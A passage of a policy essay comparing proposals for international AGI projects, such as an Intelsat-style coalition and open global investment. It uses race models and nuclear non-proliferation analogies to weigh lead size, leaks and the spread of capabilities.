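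If the project could be turned into an autocracy, it matters a great deal whether one person can control the board. The LessWrong edition of Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* includes a very simple model in a footnote. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian aims. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all of them have such aims is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four countries.

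In the model, the result for Intelsat for AGI depends heavily on the missing clause. With the founders' requirement, six leaders would have to cooperate on a major decision, and the chance is about 0.006%. If the requirement were absent and the United States held two thirds of the votes, *n* would be one and the chance would be 20%. Small figures such as 0.006% are far too optimistic because the model treats the leaders as independent. Democracies influence one another, and a powerful ally can pressure a weaker one. A 5% chance of a political shift that affected all nine countries would matter much more than anything in the formula. The model also assumes that leaders obey the rules, but a government that physically controls the data centres may not.

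Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to all countries on equal terms, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept the latter. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a fair point about the diversity of moral views, but it is unlikely to persuade the billions of people the arrangement leaves out.

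On this view, votes should be fixed in advance, because otherwise a country might gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement should also be temporary. The draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

### Why the United States might join

MacAskill suggests both rewards and threats that could persuade the United States to take part. Partners would share the cost, provide researchers and promise the project the first supply of advanced chips. American experts who were reluctant to work for their own government might also be more willing to join an international project. If that weren't enough, the allies could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill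 suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington.

Most of these threats seem unlikely today, as MacAskill says. They become more plausible if governments believe that an intelligence explosion is close and fear losing all their power to whoever gets there first. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in that situation, but also thinks it less likely that American leaders will come to believe this. The threats could also backfire, because a United States that expected to lose its chip supply would have a reason to hurry. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes chips that nobody else can currently match, is not in the founding group.

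MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries most about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power compared with well-regulated private companies. In the newsletter edition, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. The first reason directly weakens the argument about world government, which depends on a large explosion. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress from research it doesn't currently plan to continue.

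### Selling shares in the companies instead

Belfield proposes a similar coalition, a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. Belfield would combine it with an international inspection agency and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the regulation of their home government and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. This would not require a new international organisation. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Some data centres might be abroad, so that other countries could seize them if the home government broke these promises. Bostrom argues that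 property rights and company law are old and well tested, and that powerful investors in many countries would have a personal interest in defending them.

Bostrom claims this model is more practical for AGI than Intelsat's, especially if AGI is near, because today's companies already come close to it. This is a strong argument, since Intelsat took two years to negotiate, which was quick for a treaty but could be too slow for AGI, and AGI would be harder to negotiate over.

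Bostrom's claim that open investment is fairer is less relevant here because he compares it with an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of 0.96. Intelsat for AGI, however, would reserve equity for countries that could never afford to buy much.

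Shareholders would also have less protection than the allies in MacAskill's plan. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and others only one, so a few shareholders could control a widely owned company. Foreign investors would have no special veto over the AI's values. Bostrom also accepts that rivals such as China might still run their own projects. Open investment is easier to start than MacAskill's plan, but it does less to stop the company's home government from taking control at the decisive moment.

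### What governments have done

By early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted Intelsat for AGI or any other joint project to build AGI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Neither initiative would have countries build or own AI together. The European Future AI Initiative comes closer to that, though it would not restrict anyone else's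 work.

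## Does pooling research slow a race or spread dangerous capabilities?

Supporters of a joint project expect it to slow the race between developers, because a project that is far enough ahead has time to be careful. Critics expect a project with many members to leak, which would help rivals catch up and spread dangerous capabilities. Much of this dispute depends on the size of the lead and how much the competitors mind losing. A simple model relates both to the chance of disaster.

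### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

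A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but if it is too careful the second team can win by being less careful. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So it stands aside as long as

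*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.4. A leader who tried 0.6 would lose, because the second team could expect a payoff of 0.4 from undercutting and only 0.3 from standing aside.

| What changes | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
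|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Pooling doubles the lead over an outsider | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Leaks halve the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Cooperation halves the enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Supporters and critics can accept this formula and still disagree about which row a joint project would produce. Sharing technology with an outsider may reduce both the lead and the enmity, and it improves safety only if the enmity falls by a larger proportion. If sharing cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.15 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.3, safety rises to 0.5. If the enmity falls only to 0.45, safety drops to 0.33. Armstrong and colleagues lean towards cooperation and list joint projects and shared technology among the ways to reduce enmity, but they don't model leaks.

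### Removing a racer or adding one

The number of teams matters too. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range and calculate the average risk. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% |
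| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

An exclusive project such as MAGIC reduces the number of racers, which corresponds to moving left in the table, or ends the race altogether. The Frontier AI Collaborative might instead train its own frontier models while companies continue to train theirs, which would add a racer and correspond to moving right.

These are averages, however, and when everyone's capability is known, only the gap between the top two teams matters. A joint laboratory that comes a distant third has no effect, but the damage is greatest if it almost catches the leader, because the lead then shrinks to nearly zero. This is a serious problem for any plan to build a new laboratory that would catch up with the existing companies.

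The table also shows that, surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows its rival's position knows how much safety it must give up to win, and inspections and shared audits would give competitors more of this knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such information can either raise or lower the risk. States that learn they are close may race harder, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up. A state that overestimates its rival may also take risks it would have avoided with accurate information.

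The model assumes that teams choose once and can't punish each other later, that the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and that the leader always uses its entire lead for safety. A real project might use its lead for weapons or profit instead. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This excludes a terrorist group that steals an AI model and uses it to make a weapon, so the formula covers only half of the critics' case.

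### How capabilities get out

The spread of dangerous capabilities also matters, as a case in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) shows. Researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules, almost as an afterthought. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and many molecules predicted to be far more toxic than VX, the most toxic chemical then known. The company wasn't racing anyone. An organisation can be decades behind the frontier in general-purpose AI and still do great harm with one capability.

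Capabilities can spread from a project when staff leave, when someone steals the weights, when others imitate a model's answers, or when the project publishes its research. Pooling affects each route differently.

A joint project would train people from many countries, and most of them would eventually go home with knowledge that nobody can delete. MAGIC would forbid them to do similar work afterwards, but their own governments would have to enforce the ban and might want the knowledge themselves. Private companies lose staff too, so the fair comparison is with the leaks that already happen.

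Stealing the weights is much faster, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out that housing an AI system takes far less infrastructure than creating one. Pooling could make theft harder, because one well-guarded site is easier to defend than five companies, but a project that gave each member a working copy would have as many targets as members.

Wider access also lets imitators train copies on more of a model's answers, although the copies will usually be worse than the original. Published methods spread furthest, and they help readers build new models even though they don't provide a finished one.

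Publishing a model's weights combines several of these problems. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, emphasise that a developer can't undo it. Users can strip out the safeguards, train the model further to add harmful abilities, and ignore later corrections. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has benefits, including outside scrutiny and faster research, but think developers can get some of them in less risky ways, such as secure collaborations and controlled access for researchers and auditors. A joint safety project could work like this, with scientists from several countries studying a model that none of them could take away.

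A reader of Forethought's report on Intelsat thought that a project with many member countries would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. The report had left the question for future work. The reply was that some spread might be good, because it stops one group from holding all the power. The project could also limit its membership, demand strict security from members and contractors, and share much less technical information than Intelsat did. Member countries would also have less reason to build frontier AI themselves, or to publish it.

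The last point is the strongest, because it compares the project with what its members would otherwise do. A country that would have built and published its own model may leak less as a member than as a competitor. But this can't be true of most countries, because they have no frontier programme to give up.

### How much of a lead pooling could buy

In the plan for an Intelsat for AGI, Forethought's MacAskill argues that a coalition could have a larger lead than a US government project because it combines more countries' resources. A larger lead would give it more room to pause during an intelligence explosion and less pressure to develop dangerous military applications. But its bureaucracy might also make it fall behind. MacAskill accepts that AGI may come earlier under the plan, through training runs 3 to 10 times larger than otherwise, in return for control over the pace.

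As noted earlier, Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the project's compute would match any particular model roughly a year later, and a rival with a third of it would do so roughly six months later. If the compute needed fell fiftyfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same compute advantages would give the project leads of only about seven months and three and a half months.

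The larger run also brings AGI forward by about as much time as it puts the project ahead. If the project then waited out its whole lead, the world would get a system of that power at roughly the time it would have anyway, but researchers could spend those months studying the real system instead of guessing about it. The larger run therefore makes sense if safety research on the actual system is much more productive than research done beforehand, and if the project really does wait.

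Whether the lead survives a leak also depends on what is leaked. If all of the project's methods became public at once, a rival would still lack the chips, so the lead calculated above would survive. Theft of the weights would eliminate it immediately. A project whose advantage lies in compute should therefore guard the weights first, and can be somewhat less strict about its methods. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

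In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build up a "healthy lead" and use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. Both objections also apply to a coalition in which the United States holds most of the votes. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that appears harmless, but think the risk would grow if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A wide lead could therefore provoke an attack, a danger that the race model doesn't capture.

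### Restricting less and sharing more

MacAskill has since criticised proposals for international projects, including his own, as too restrictive, because a ban on all frontier training outside the project would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at especially dangerous abilities. These abilities are automating AI research or chip design, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

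MacAskill singles out AI research because automating it could set off an intelligence explosion, which he sees as the source of most of the other dangers. Companies could still train other large models, either under a licence or under a rule that prohibits only the dangerous kind. He doesn't firmly prefer either option, since licensing is more restrictive but prohibition is riskier. Training large models is so expensive that only a handful of companies would need close oversight, which might mean testing models periodically during training or having project supervisors on the company's staff.

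Governments would meanwhile subsidise AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting, analysing policy or finding treaties that benefit both sides. Outsiders would get these systems too, so they would have less reason to build their own industry, and as they grew richer they would have more to lose from a confrontation. In the race model's terms, the project would lower enmity by sharing the helpful systems while protecting its lead in the dangerous ones.

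MacAskill concedes that the restrictions might miss a dangerous ability, and that someone might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with further training. When a reader asked how to clearly define AI that can do AI research, MacAskill compared the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though the law can't define every instance. But fraud is rarely a company's main business, whereas this rule could restrict one of an AI company's main products. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, and a model that writes good software for a bank can also write it for an AI laboratory. MacAskill expects companies to comply partly because they could still make large profits from permitted systems. Those profits are doubtful if the rule covers the best programming models, but exempting those models would make the rule ineffective.

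### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a more direct bargain, in which a lagging state gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

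In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI", which benefits the state that gets there first and harms the other. Along the way, either state's research may cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and it shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends for good.

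Whether the two sides agree depends on how far apart they are. In one worked example with high stakes, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If the gap is two discoveries, both sides accept. If it is three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect arises when the ordinary benefits of AI research are large enough that even a distant laggard would keep going. When those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out.

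This is a problem for the argument that a joint project should get as far ahead as possible. A wider lead always increases safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but in this one, a coalition with most of the world's chips might be so far ahead that it had no reason to keep sharing. Countries outside the coalition would expect this and race.

The same reasoning explains why paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a payment deal, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to return, and then the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement. MacAskill's plan offers outsiders API access and a share of the profits, which look much more like payments.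 They spread less capability, but that also leaves outsiders with less protection against a broken promise.

Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive in some cases even when one side can't observe whether the other is cheating. They also doubt that information is as harmful as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, because that result assumes teams know exactly what they must do to beat each other. Nobody yet knows what it takes to build transformative AI. Any agreement also requires some information, since a state can't punish a violation it has no way to suspect.

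The nuclear record gives the bargain mixed support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Yet Stafford and Trager cite some studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons and get them. One of those studies also finds that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. The help seems to have spread the capability while the treaty restrained its use, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Such a system can at least start small. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 countries now belong to the agency.

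The model includes only two states and assumes that shared knowledge causes no further accidents, so it too ignores theft and terrorism. Using a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when two states are bitter rivals, the one close behind may deploy a technology before making it safe, and that the risk to both can fall if it catches up.

### Monopoly, non-proliferation or safety research

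Studies that compare whole strategies don't clearly favour joint projects. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager see one large advantage in an international monopoly, which is that it needs less intrusive inspection than a system of limits on national programmes, because inspectors don't have to judge what each training run is for. They suggest that the United States and the European Union together might get so far ahead that other great powers couldn't hope to catch up. Caps on everyone's development, by contrast, could keep many competitors close together, which is the most dangerous arrangement in the race model.

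But they also warn that one state might capture the monopoly, and that poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. If fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the world would need some form of global verification as well as control of the frontier. They think the most feasible option is non-proliferation, in which a few powers keep the technology and others share its benefits. Even that fails if those powers keep taking risks to outdo each other. They conclude that it is too soon to know which approach would work best.

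Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) argue in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* that the answer depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment is, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Cooperative development does best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. A push for strategic advantage becomes more attractive when there is less time or alignment is moderately hard, though this strategy itself creates the most risk. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least achievable option. In reply to a reader, they conceded that weighting all the scenarios by probability would probably favour a moratorium more. These conclusions are awkward for joint projects, since supporters often argue for them on the grounds that AGI is near and difficult to control.

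Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical of both bans and monopolies. They list *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, among the calls for international restrictions or a moratorium rather than the proposals for a research monopoly. They argue that better algorithms will eventually make restrictions easy to evade, an objection that also applies to MAGIC's cap. A monopoly, they say, faces some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy.

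Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research "might succeed even if other initiatives fail". No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as a first step. Even research by one country could help if it published the results.

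This approach avoids the hardest part of the dispute, because the partners don't have to share their best models or stop building them. But it also does less to slow the race, because the countries would still compete. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, they would still have a reason to skip any precaution that slowed them down. Shared research helps most where it makes precautions less burdensome. The nuclear precedent may also make the approach look more promising than it is, because simple safety devices are easier to share than complex ones. Scientists can explain complex devices only by working closely together, which is when secrets are most likely to slip out.
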